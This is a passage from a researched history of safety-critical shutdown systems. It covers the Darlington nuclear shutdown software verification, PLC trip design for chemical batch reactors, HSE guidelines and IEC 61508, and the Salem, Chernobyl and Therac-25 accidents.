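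*Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how Ontario Hydro and AECL applied the method. One team turned the requirements for each shutdown system into tables, using the existing documents and the knowledge of CANDU specialists. Another team wrote a table for every subprogram in the code, and a separate team compared the two sets. Where the tables differed mathematically, the analysts worked out whether the program would behave differently. They presented their findings to the board's staff in a walkthrough that an independent consultant moderated.

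Almost all of this work was done by hand. At one point, 25 to 30 people were working on the verification, mainly using spreadsheets. Ontario Hydro hired Wassyng for six weeks, and he stayed for nearly ten months. Kelly, who was also on the project, remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for about a year, although Parnas had said that inspectors needed quiet time to think. In Kelly's account, one sample routine of 34 executable lines needed about 21 pages of tables. The specifications, code and proofs for each shutdown system filled 25 thick binders.

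The inspection of Shutdown System One started in August 1989, and the board allowed the reactor to operate at low power in November. The board licensed full power in February 1990, after the inspection of Shutdown System Two.

### What the inspection found and cost

The participants disagreed about the results. According to Parnas, the review exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the work on the requirements, reported no design problems or major discrepancies, and thought the proofs had done little except convince the board. Craigen and colleagues, who interviewed both sides, concluded that the inspection had found discrepancies and that engineers had changed the code in a few cases where safety was an issue. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the developers' statement that no safety-related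 problem was found. Craigen and colleagues' survey does not describe the faults in enough detail to show whether any would have prevented a shutdown.

Leveson's method started from hazards instead of requirements, and analysts drew fault trees for the code itself. They found no error that could lead to a hazard, but the analysis prompted 42 changes. Kelly reports that the regulator did not consider this analysis sufficient.

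Engineers also continued testing the trip program. Its response could depend on some earlier readings it had stored, so they tested random sequences of plant conditions as well as single values. They debated whether to reset the program's memory periodically, which would shorten the histories they had to test, and eventually did so to some extent. Parnas was not convinced by the station's test results. Staff were processing them by hand and had fallen months behind, and he found a discrepancy in the one he asked to see.

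Estimates of the cost of verification differ widely. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars, including the hardware, and that $4 million of this went to verification. The walkthroughs took about 35 person-years. Kelly estimates that verification cost more than $18 million, assuming that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. His figure is rough, and much of the gap comes from his assumption of a larger staff and a longer week.

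The delay could have cost more than either estimate. Ontario Hydro paid $20 million a month in interest on the station and attributed at least two or three months of delay, perhaps as much as a year, to the shutdown systems. Two months would have cost $40 million. Parnas noted that vibration and bearing problems had also held up the plant, so the software may not account for all of the delay. Ontario Hydro had expected computers to save $1 million. When the licensing trouble arose, it considered going back to relays and analogue instruments, but obtaining the equipment would have taken a year.

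Kelly is harsher than his former managers. He writes that the whole exercise cost more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". In his view, the inspectors concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and neglected the compiler, the timing, the computer's arithmetic and the small operating program that Shutdown System Two relied on. Asmis answers that the greatest risk was in code written by hand from informal specifications. The compilers had a good record in service, so the board relied on tests to check their output. That is a sensible way to divide the effort, but it means the tables never proved that the whole machine would work.

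Parnas thought restructuring the code first would have made the inspection cheaper. Ontario Hydro and AECL, with Leveson's support, denied that their refusal to restructure the code had caused the difficulty. They blamed changing licensing rules and the lack of an agreed standard for such software.

### The redesign

In its letter of February 1990, the board called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term. The licence allowed no changes to it, because the board would have had to repeat almost the entire inspection to judge whether a change was safe. Ontario Hydro had chosen computers partly because it expected programs to be easy to change, but it could not change these until it redesigned them.

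During the 1990s, Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote their own standard and developed new software for both shutdown systems, with Parnas as a consultant. The new design used information hiding, which they had rejected in 1988. Engineers listed the changes they expected and confined each one to a single module. They specified constants as ranges, so that staff could later change a value within its range without a new proof.

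This time the developers wrote the requirements and the design as tables from the start. They could then check the design against the requirements and the code against the design, in two smaller steps. According to Lawford and Wassyng, custom software converted the tables into theorems, and a program called PVS helped prove that the design met most of the functional requirements. The regulator no longer examined everything. After the developers finished, its staff chose one part of the system and followed it through every document, so the developers could not prepare that part specially.

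Parnas, Asmis and Madey argued in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* that systematic comparison of this kind would permit the use of software in many safety-critical applications. At Darlington the comparison was practical only because the shutdown programs were separate from the control program. Wassyng and colleagues put the shutdown software at 30,000 to 40,000 lines and the control software at more than 500,000. If the effort had grown only in proportion to length, inspecting the control software in the same way would have taken about 500 person-years. Asmis confirms that nobody formally inspected the control software, because the method was too laborious. The board could accept this because the control computers had no part in either shutdown system.

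## Shutdown logic in chemical plants, 1977 to 1998

A CANDU shutdown system responded to every trip in the same way, by putting neutron absorbers into the core. A trip in a chemical plant may have to move a dozen valves, and the safe position of some of them depends on what is in the vessel at the time. Chemical engineers therefore had to design the shutdown itself as carefully as the monitor that triggered it.

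By the 1980s, engineers often wrote shutdown logic for a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that began as a replacement for relay panels. In 1987, Margetts worked through the design of one such automatic shutdown, or trip, in *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers*.

### Margetts's batch reactor

A batch reactor makes its product one vesselful at a time. In Margetts's example, the main program tests the equipment, adds the first reagent, adjusts the temperature, adds the second reagent, completes the reaction, then cools and empties the vessel. Cooling water removes the heat.

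If a fault occurs during charging or discharging, the program can simply abandon its sequence and set the valves to their safe states. Once the reaction is under way, that response could be dangerous, because the reagents in the vessel keep producing heat after the inlet valves have closed. Margetts's trip instead opens a valve in the base of the reactor and drops the batch into a tank of cold water, which quenches the reaction. If the trip fails and the pressure builds up, it breaks a bursting disc, a thin plate at the top of the vessel that ruptures at a set pressure without any sensor, power or program.

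| Phase | Condition | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Any failure | Abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe states |
| Reaction | Temperature, pressure or level passes an alarm limit | Alert the operator, who intervenes |
| Reaction | Temperature, pressure or level passes a safe limit | Drop the batch into cold water |
| Reaction | The trip fails and the pressure keeps rising | The bursting disc relieves the vessel |
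| Discharging | Any failure | Abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe states |

The program can select the correct response only if its record of the phase is correct. If it still records "charging" after the reaction has begun, a high temperature will make it close the inlet valves while the batch continues to heat itself. The bursting disc also protects against this error because it responds to pressure in any phase.

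*Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) describes an accident at a plant where the computer was to respond to any fault, in any phase of the process, by leaving all the controlled variables as they were and sounding an alarm. The computer was also supposed to increase the cooling water immediately after adding a catalyst. A fault arose just after the catalyst had gone in, so the computer held the cooling at its earlier rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the air.

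Aiken's optimising computer also left its outputs at their last values when it failed a test. That was reasonable for a continuous process that ordinary controllers kept steady, but less so for a batch that is changing quickly because it has fresh catalyst in it.

### Failure positions and the order of actions

Black writes in *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries* that most component failures produce a low signal or none, so designers normally make a low output drive the plant to its safe state. On Margetts's reactor, a low output would let springs close the inlet valves and open the cooling valves. The dump valve opens when a pilot valve vents the air from its diaphragm, so a general loss of compressed air would dump the batch, as a trip would.

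When the air supply fails, a spring moves the valve to the same position whatever phase the batch is in. If the vessel is still filling, the dump valve will open and drop a partial charge that may have been in no danger. Losing this material is usually acceptable if the air seldom fails.

The electrical side of the dump valve seems to work the other way. Margetts counts a broken circuit to the pilot valve's solenoid among the dangerous faults, and it would be dangerous only if the solenoid needed current to vent the air. With such a design, the plant doesn't lose a batch every time a wire breaks, but somebody has to find the break before the valve is next needed. Margetts suggests that the PLC monitor the current in the circuit. Zero current indicates a break, a high current indicates a faulty diode, and a current that falls too slowly after a test indicates a faulty capacitor.

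Some valves are designed to stay in position when their air supply fails. *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (Brazendale, 1995) describes an accident with one such valve, which controlled gas to a reactor and received its commands as a train of pulses from a special output card. One ground connection was missing at the card's terminal, so the card also responded to commands meant for a different card. The fault stayed hidden for six years, until a particular combination of plant conditions caused the valve to open, which ruptured a vent line and released noxious gas.

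The order of the actions also matters. Margetts's trip opens the dump valve first because dumping ends the hazard. It then opens the cooling valves and the vent, closes the inlet valves, and monitors the level in the reactor. Opening the vent helps the liquid drain and prevents a vacuum that can damage the reactor walls.

The trip program checks that the dump valve has opened and that the batch is leaving. The first check alone would miss a blocked outlet. The designer must also decide what the program does when a check fails. If the program waited for a position switch before opening the cooling valves, a faulty switch could halt the whole shutdown. It is usually safer for the program to warn the operator and continue the shutdown.

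An orderly stop can also turn ordinary equipment into safety equipment. Black gives the example of a machine with a guard around its moving parts. If a switch on the guard cuts the power directly, nothing else has to work for the operator to be safe. The owner may prefer to stop the machine step by step to reduce downtime. But the operator's safety then depends on the equipment that controls those steps, so engineers have to assess it as safety equipment.

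### Latches, resets and bypasses

After the batch has gone into the water, the readings that caused the trip return to normal, but a latch keeps the inlet valves from reopening, as in a relay circuit. In a PLC, the latch is a value in memory that a power failure could erase, so the program should start up in the tripped state.

A manual reset should only give the operator permission to restart. If it also reopened the valves, someone could start a new batch just by acknowledging a fault. The designer can also block the reset while any reading is outside its limit.

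Operators can confuse a reset, which puts a protective function back into service, with an override, which takes it out of service. In *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process Operations*, Pearson, an inspector at HSE, reports a serious incident at a chemical plant that handled highly toxic substances. After abnormally high pressure caused a trip, operators should have reset the protective function but overrode it by mistake. The pressure rose too high again, and the plant released some of its contents. The two controls therefore need to look and work differently. Pearson called for careful design of displays and controls, and for training that prepares operators for busy periods.

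Some overrides are unavoidable. Suppose a trip stops a pump when the flow falls below a limit. There is no flow before the pump starts, so the trip would prevent it from starting. The designer adds a start-up bypass that ignores low flow for the first 30 seconds. The bypass has to last longer than a normal start but end before the lack of flow does damage. If flow normally appears within 15 seconds and the pump overheats after two minutes without it, 30 seconds is suitable. If a normal start takes longer than the pump can survive without flow, no time limit will work, and the designer needs another measurement, such as the pump's temperature.

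The operator shouldn't be able to renew the bypass indefinitely. Otherwise, an operator could run the pump for five minutes without protection by pressing the start button ten times in a row. A designer can combine IEEE 279's rule on automatic removal with a timer, so that the bypass ends when flow appears or the time runs out, whichever comes first.

Maintenance bypasses are harder to limit because repairs have no fixed length. Pearson cites a study by the Norwegian research foundation SINTEF, which found that human error in operation or maintenance was one of the main causes of spurious shutdowns offshore. Welding, for example, affected fire detectors. Staff therefore have good reason to disable the detectors before welding, and someone must remember to restore them afterwards. Black's questions for reviewers include how operators can defeat protection, how the plant displays and logs each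 bypass, and what procedures apply.

Batch plants need fewer bypasses, because technicians can do most of their work between batches. Margetts pointed out that they could test the whole safety system for every batch if necessary, and could even empty each batch through the dump valve. For the single channel in the earlier calculation, testing daily instead of quarterly would cut the probability of failure on demand from 0.0125 to about 0.00014, if the tests revealed every fault. Emptying the vessel through the dump valve tests the valve but not the temperature sensor.

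To test pressure sensors, Margetts suggested pressurising the whole vessel, so that technicians would not have to isolate a sensor and then remember to reconnect it. The PLC would keep the operator closely involved by prompting them through a list of tests, because Margetts did not want testing to be fully automatic.

### Recording which signal came first

A shutdown disturbs many measurements at once. The flow, level and pressure will soon leave their normal ranges and set off their own alarms if a stirrer stops and the trip dumps the batch. Isaac had found that operators often could not tell which measurement had caused a shutdown. "First-up" indication solves this with another latch. The first signal sets the latch, which then prevents later signals from registering as first. A reset should not erase the record before someone has read it.

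In a PLC, the record is only as precise as the program's timing. If the PLC reads its inputs every tenth of a second and two signals change between readings, the program cannot determine which changed first. It should then record both, because otherwise it will record whichever it examines first.

Pearson notes that shutdown systems could by then send first-up indications, faults and overrides to the control system's screens, which might be in another building or on another oil platform. But operators and computers can both receive too much data. A British refinery had fires and explosions after its operators received more alarms than they could handle and lost control. Another British plant released flammable or toxic material because data transfers had overloaded a computer's processor and memory. Pearson thought that HSE's check-lists would have prevented both accidents, but the relevant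 question on a check-list is easier to find once an accident has happened.

### Leveson on recovery inside the program

A program can also create an unsafe condition. Leveson, who later worked on the Darlington software, was studying how a program might detect and deal with such conditions while it ran. *Building Safe Software* (Leveson, 1986) lists several ways to detect them, including watchdog timers, external monitors and assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point in a program. She wanted monitors to detect an unsafe state quickly, be independent of the program they watched, and add as little complexity as possible.

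Leveson thought that deciding what to check was harder than building the check. She proposed choosing the checks by drawing a fault tree for the program. For Margetts's reactor, the analyst would assume that the program has left the dump valve shut above the safe temperature, then trace the instructions backwards to see how this could happen. If the instruction to open the valve runs only when a stored value is "reaction", a wrong value is enough to cause the hazard, so that is a good place for a check. If every path backwards leads to a contradiction, the program's logic cannot cause the hazard, although a hardware fault still might.

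Leveson divides recovery, the step after detection, into two types. In backward recovery, the computer returns to an earlier state, preferably one from before the fault, and continues with alternative code. It does not diagnose the fault, and it relies on the alternative code being better. Backward recovery can repair a corrupted calculation, but it cannot remove catalyst already added to a reactor. Forward recovery moves the system from its present state to an acceptable one, as the trip does when it dumps the batch.

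Recovery can also mean reduced operation instead of a full shutdown. Black writes that automatic action after a control failure may put parts of a plant on standby, or make a distillation column return all its product to itself. The column keeps running without producing anything, so staff can resume production quickly after the repair. This works only if the column is safe to leave in that condition.

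Leveson's most ambitious idea came from computer security. Programmers would put the safety-critical routines and data into a small protected part of the software and limit other programs' authority to activate or change them. In the reactor, the batch program could request that an inlet valve open, and the protected part would block the request if the temperature was too high. A dangerous command might also require several confirmations, or approval from a person with a source of information besides the computer. Engineers would then have less software to verify, but they would have to prove that no fault in the rest of the software could interfere with the protected part. Leveson accepted that the two might be difficult to separate.

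Interlocks and fault trees for physical equipment were established practice by 1986. Programmers had also implemented assertions, watchdog timers and external monitors. The protected core was still a proposal, and so was Leveson's method for choosing the checks. The published examples of software fault trees covered two programs of about 1,000 lines each, and nobody knew how large a program the method could handle.

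### One controller or two

A PLC that runs a batch can also trip it, which has advantages. Margetts points out that PLCs can exchange data over simple cables, which cost much less than wiring every signal separately. A combined controller also has the information needed to choose the right shutdown for the current phase of the batch. A separate protection system must determine the phase from its own sensors or take it from the control system's value, which may be wrong. Margetts's design has such a link, because the main sequence starts the sequence that checks the reaction.

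Wilson and Black add that manufacturers already make control systems highly reliable because lost production is expensive. Control failures often cause most of the demands on a protection system, so some plants might not need a separate one if engineers could show that these failures were very rare. Wilson and Black note, however, that the sensors and valves may be less reliable than the controllers.

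The main argument against combining control and trip systems is that they can share faults. When conventional controllers lost power, all their outputs went low together, which was the safe direction, and dangerous failures usually happened one at a time. Black says engineers often sized relief valves on that assumption. If four feed valves can each admit 10 tonnes an hour and the relief valve can discharge 10, the vessel can survive one feed valve failing open. But if the four share a computer output module, one fault can open them all, and the relief valve has only a quarter of the capacity needed. If the trip runs on the same computer, it may be unable to close them.

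Even where protection is separate, the designer has to decide which valves should share a module. If a module's valves are on different parts of the plant, each relief valve has to handle only one failure, but operators have to deal with trouble in several places. Putting them all on one part makes the fault easier to diagnose, but that part then needs more relief capacity.

Software adds further risks. Programs are hard to test completely, and Margetts also warned that a PLC might not fail to a known state and that suppliers changed their products before anyone had much experience with them. PLCs were also easy to reprogram, which increases the risk Summers saw in merged systems, that a change to the control program may accidentally alter protection. A fault in such a program can also affect protection directly, as in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software where earlier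 models had hardware interlocks.

A separate system can also be too elaborate. Pearson observed that designers had sought near-perfect availability in the electronics even though the valves were far less reliable, and that the added complexity led to more component defects and maintenance errors. Suppose the logic fails on one demand in 10,000 and the valve on one in 100. Making the logic ten times more reliable would reduce the overall chance of failure by less than 1 per cent, far less than adding a second valve would.

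### The British guidelines

HSE issued a booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981, and its full guidelines on programmable electronic systems followed in June 1987 (Bell, Clark and Pearson, 1988). Jones explains in *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* that the guidelines covered a safety system's configuration, its reliability and the overall quality of the work. Designers were to assess the hazards, decide what level of safety the plant needed, design the system, and audit it with a series of questions. They were also to assume that the software contained faults.

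The guidelines called for judging a new system against what had been accepted for conventional equipment. Pearson later found this comparison hard to apply to a data highway, which carries many signals on one cable. Unlike a relay circuit, a data highway is in constant use and monitors itself, but when it fails the plant may lose many functions at once.

Companies did not have to follow the guidelines. If an inspector found a dangerous system, the company could correct it in any way that worked. If it did nothing, HSE could take action under the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

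The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), whose members buy and run industrial plant, then wrote a more specific guide for the process industries. Black, who worked for BP, described its four categories. Category 0 covers devices that protect people and act by themselves, such as relief valves and bursting discs. Category 1 systems, such as PLC trips, also protect people but need an outside source of energy. Category 2 systems protect the environment, equipment or production, and Category 3 is the control system.

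EEMUA generally advised designers to separate protection from control, which would make assessment much less work. It expected the two to be combined on small equipment such as packaging machines and burners. It also wanted designers to use as few Category 1 systems as possible, and to consider first whether changing the process or the vessel would remove the need for one. On Margetts's reactor, for example, if a bursting disc could protect people by itself, the PLC trip would only have to protect the batch and the equipment. The trip would then fall into Category 2, and HSE's guidelines would not apply to it.

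Where programmable equipment was necessary, EEMUA advised users to choose systems that allowed as little change as possible. A PLC that an engineer configures from standard functions leaves less room for error than a minicomputer with a specially written program.

Incident reports supported HSE's emphasis on design and procedures. Jones had about fifty reports, collected over a few months. Roughly half involved software problems, a third misunderstandings between operators and computers, a third maintenance, and only a tenth faults in computer hardware. The groups overlap, and companies often did not report near misses, so the proportions are rough.

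### From the guidelines to IEC 61508

Users of the 1987 guidelines wanted a standard that applied across industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began to write one. By 1992 it had circulated separate drafts on software and on complete systems. These became draft IEC 1508, which the IEC renumbered as IEC 61508. Its first parts appeared in 1998.

The standard assigns each protection system one of four safety integrity levels. A level 1 system may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a level 4 system may fail on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands.

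To see how an engineer chooses a level, suppose the owner of the steam-heated vessel will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. Under the 1995 draft, engineers could not assume that an ordinary control system would cause demands less often than once in ten years. The trip may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 500, which requires level 2. If the engineers build the control system to the standard too and show that it causes a demand only once a century, the trip may fail on up to one demand in 50, and level 1 is enough.

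Wilson and Black thought this could sometimes be cheaper. But the owner would have to manage the whole control system as a safety system throughout its life, and they expected significant resistance from the process industry. The calculation also assumes that a fault in the control system does not disable the trip, which is hard to defend if both run on one controller.

Brazendale warned against "the numbers game", and the draft limited what designers could claim from calculations. They could simply combine the levels of two electronic protection systems only if the systems worked in different ways, used different technologies, were physically separate, and shared no critical parts or maintenance procedures. Supporting services, such as power supplies, also had to fail mainly in the safe direction. If any of these conditions was not met, the designers had to show that common-cause failures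 were rare enough.

Since nobody could calculate the failure rate of software in the same way, the draft recommended development methods for each level. For example, it highly recommended structured design methods at every level, but highly recommended mathematical specification and proof only at level 4. These methods should reduce errors, but they do not measure how many remain.

The draft also covered a system's whole life, from the first hazard analysis to removal from service. Brazendale justified this with HSE's analysis of 34 incidents.

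| Stage at which the main cause arose | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 |

A test at the end of a project compares the system with its specification, so it will not reveal errors in the specification. Brazendale acknowledged that the sample was too small to represent all control-system failures. HSE kept the 1995 analysis in the revised edition of *Out of control* (2003) and considered its lessons still valid.

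In *A Case History of the Application of Draft International Standards IEC 1508*, Tuff and Beale describe how the draft affected one plant. Allied Colloids, a British chemical company, was adding a computer control system to a plant that handled toxic and flammable materials, some of which could polymerise and give off heat. The project team debated at length how much protection the control system could provide. The system's suppliers confirmed that they had designed it mainly for control and had not rigorously assessed it against the draft's criteria for protection. The team therefore added a separate protection system, which was also programmable.

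Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that by May 2002 the standard had replaced the British guidelines as the basis for design, although HSE had not yet amended its own documents.

### Safety as component failure

An integrity level describes how reliably a protection system carries out its specified functions. Critics object that this approach treats safety as a matter of component failure. Leveson had made the underlying argument in 1986, before the IEC drafts existed. She wrote that most accidents originate where subsystems meet, often through unplanned interactions, and that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe.

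The accident with the catalyst, for example, started with a fault, but the computer then held the cooling water at the wrong rate because its specification required it to. A more reliable computer would also have held it at that rate.

The standard partly answers this objection. It requires a hazard analysis before anyone chooses an integrity level, and its supporters knew that specifications were the largest source of failures in HSE's sample. It also counts design mistakes as failures, not just broken parts. But a hazard analysis had also been done at the plant with the catalyst. Following the standard makes the analysis more thorough, but an integrity level doesn't show whether the analysts have thought of every dangerous interaction.

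Leveson also warned that people trust calculated figures too much and forget the assumptions behind them. She gave the example of the *Titanic*, whose designers had assumed that at most four of its sixteen watertight compartments would flood, but the iceberg opened five.

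## Accidents and experiments that tested independence, 1979 to 2017

An integrity level depends partly on the assumption that the redundant parts of a protection system fail for separate reasons. In 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed together after the plant had neglected both, although no electrical fault connected them.

### Salem: a trip signal without a trip

In a Westinghouse reactor such as Salem Unit 1, an electric current holds the control rods above the core. The current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so the rods fall if either breaker opens. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment had a coil that stayed energised in normal running. When the protection logic removed the voltage, a latch was supposed to release and a lever was supposed to lift the breaker's trip bar. The shunt trip needed current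 to open the breaker. An automatic scram used only the undervoltage attachments, while the manual scram switch used both devices.

On 25 February 1983 the reactor was starting up and at 12 per cent power when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The logic sent the correct trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators scrammed the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the plant's event reports, the latches in both undervoltage attachments had jammed, and the manual scram succeeded because it also activated the shunt trips.

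The undervoltage attachment was fail-safe if it lost voltage, but not if its latch stuck. The shunt trip, which needed power to work, shut the reactor down even though Salem's safety analysis did not rely on it.

NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) attributed the failure mainly to wear accelerated by poor lubrication and improper maintenance. The plant had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. At Unit 2, one breaker had already failed in a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on both units under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, but did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The Unit 1 breakers opened correctly on 20 February but failed within days.

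The work order for the January job described it as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance reviewed it. The list that staff used to classify equipment did not include the breakers, although every automatic scram depended on them. The company later checked about 15,670 work orders classed as unrelated to safety and found that staff had misclassified only 35 under the rules of the time, though documents were missing for another 132.

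The exact cause remained uncertain because someone had lubricated the attachments afterward, and nobody could then reproduce the failure. Westinghouse examined one attachment and ruled out faults in design or manufacture. The NRC's consultants found rough latch surfaces that apparently dated from before 1973, when Westinghouse began smoothing them by hand. The NRC also thought the breakers had operated more often than their designers intended, so its staff rejected a proposal to test the shunt trips weekly, which would have added wear.

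### Why nobody noticed the first failure

The same two breakers had already failed on 22 February. The plant lost part of its electrical supply, and with it control of the feedwater. The operators saw the water level falling and decided to scram the reactor. One of them pulled the handle off the switch by mistake and had to refit it, but the manual scram still came only about three seconds after the automatic signal.

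Because the rods had gone in, nothing looked wrong. The operators cleared the first-up alarm without noting what had caused it. The company reviewed the event without a formal procedure, focused on the manual scram and the electrical trouble, and restarted the reactor with both breakers defective. A computer had printed the sequence of events, but staff did not examine the printout closely until 26 February, after questions from the NRC.

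Even on 25 February, the operators took about 30 minutes to recognise that the protection system had failed. Some distrusted the alarm panel because neighbouring panels had given trouble, and checked other instruments before acting.

The NRC's staff then considered telling operators to scram the reactor by hand as soon as the panel showed a demand for a scram. Epler, the consultant who had warned about common causes in 1969, objected that an immediate manual scram would conceal a failed automatic one, according to NRC's *ACRS Meeting Minutes of the Electrical Systems Subcommittee Meeting* (1983). The staff answered that operators should not look for faults while the reactor was at power, and could check afterwards. Scramming first is safer, but the automatic system's failure may go unnoticed if nobody checks afterwards.

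The plant analysis also shows how much the shared neglect mattered. In its model, one breaker has a 0.15 per cent chance of failing on demand, and if it fails, the other has a 19 per cent chance of failing too. Both therefore fail on about 285 demands in a million, compared with about two in a million if the failures were independent. The analysis put the chance of core damage at about one in 430 for each event. That is probably too high for these two events, because the analysts used a general model and did not allow for the reactor's low power.

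### Fixing the equipment or the maintenance

NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) required American plants to find the cause of every unscheduled shutdown before restarting, and to confirm that the safety equipment had responded properly. Plants also had to classify safety components correctly and test equipment after maintenance. Those with breakers like Salem's had to connect the shunt trip to the automatic signal.

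The staff also wanted Westinghouse reactors to have a second, different scram system. William Kerr, who chaired the subcommittee, asked how more equipment would correct a failure that the staff blamed on poor maintenance and management. A maintenance department that neglects one system may well neglect the other. But the shunt trips were in the same breakers, under the same maintenance department, and they worked both times, so diversity gave some protection even against a shared human cause.

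The 1984 rule required a diverse scram system in reactors from Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, but it did not settle the matter in the staff's favour for Westinghouse plants. Those plants had to add separate equipment that trips the turbine and starts the backup feedwater, which limits the damage if the control rods fail to insert.

### Chernobyl: a scram that first strengthened the reaction

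At Salem the trip signal did not move the rods. At Chernobyl, on 26 April 1986, the rods started to move, and at first they probably raised the reactor's power.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows through channels in a large block of graphite. Graphite sustains the chain reaction by slowing neutrons, while water mostly absorbs them. Most control rods had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging below it. When operators withdrew a rod completely, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core, with about 1.25 metres of water beneath it. During a scram the absorber entered at the top, but the graphite moved down and displaced the water at the bottom. The reaction could therefore grow stronger in the lower core for a few seconds.

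The effect was small when many rods were already partly inserted. But operators used the same rods for routine control, and that night they had withdrawn nearly all of them to keep the reactor running at low power. Operating rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 inserted rods, and later calculations put the actual reserve at about eight. No automatic trip enforced the limit. The operators' placement of the rods therefore determined whether a scram would at first lower or raise the power.

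The staff were testing whether a turbine could keep supplying electricity to some of the pumps as it slowed down. They began at 01:23:04 by shutting off the steam to the turbine, and four cooling pumps slowed with it. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast. The control rods needed about 18 seconds to go in fully, and they jammed before they got there. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further as more water boiled. The reactor was destroyed within seconds.

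In 1986, the IAEA's safety advisory group relied on a Soviet account that mainly blamed the operators. Its revised report, INSAG-7, published as IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put more weight on the reactor's design, though the IAEA says the group stood by its general conclusions of 1986. Engineers had measured the rod effect in 1983 at another RBMK, Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it before the accident.

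The initial cause of the rise in power is still disputed. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two explanations. One is that the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water caused boiling at the bottom of the core, which started the runaway. The other is that the rods started it after the operator pressed the button. According to INSAG-7, the falling water flow was at least partly responsible for starting the rise, and the rod effect was probably decisive.

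Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, rejected the first explanation in Nuclear Engineering International. He wrote that the flow had fallen by only 10 per cent in 36 seconds, that the automatic regulator had compensated, and that the recorded power had not risen. If he was right, the scram started the accident. Dyatlov had served a prison sentence for his part in the accident and had a motive to blame the design, but his argument rests on a power record that other people could inspect.

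Engineers altered the remaining RBMK reactors in ways that make sense under either explanation. They redesigned the rods so that no column of water remained below the graphite, and raised the required reserve to between 43 and 48 rods. They also made the scram faster, and they put permanent absorbers into the core so that boiling would add less to the reaction.

### Therac-25: the interlocks that hid an error

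While AECL was developing the Darlington shutdown computers, it also sold the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, which struck a metal target placed between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. The danger was that the machine could fire the full-strength beam with no target in its path. On an earlier machine, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. On the Therac-25, AECL left most of these checks to the software that also controlled the machine.

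In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to electrons. She finished the correction within the eight seconds or so that the machine needed to set its magnets. One part of the program registered the change, but another did not. The turntable moved to its electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180. A second patient in Tyler suffered a similar overdose three weeks later.

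The machine measured the dose with sensors that were meant to detect a beam this intense. Instead, the beam saturated them, and the console showed that the patient had received too little radiation.

A physicist in Chicago later found the same error in the Therac-20. Students there often typed in odd sequences of commands, and the machine blew fuses and tripped its breakers. After he heard about Tyler, he connected these shutdowns with rapid editing at the console. The hardware interlocks had been containing a dangerous error, of a kind that could kill once AECL removed them, but users had regarded the trips as spurious. The older machine's good record depended on the interlocks as well as the software, so it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about the software alone.

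AECL had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch and changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position. It claimed to have improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but the Tyler accidents happened afterwards.

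The last known overdose, at Yakima in Washington State, came from a different programming error. The program added one to a stored number on each pass through a set-up routine and checked the turntable only if the number was not zero. The number could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. Correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented this accident.

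AECL's most important remedy, which did not depend on finding every such error, was a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner observe that it protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. They also point out that the Therac-25 was unusual, because most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the requirements, not in the code. A circuit that measures radiation can protect against both kinds of mistake. But thirty years later, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

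### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. Lauber had thought this hardly feasible, and Adams and Svoboda had recommended something close to it, but none of them had measured how often separately written programs fail together.

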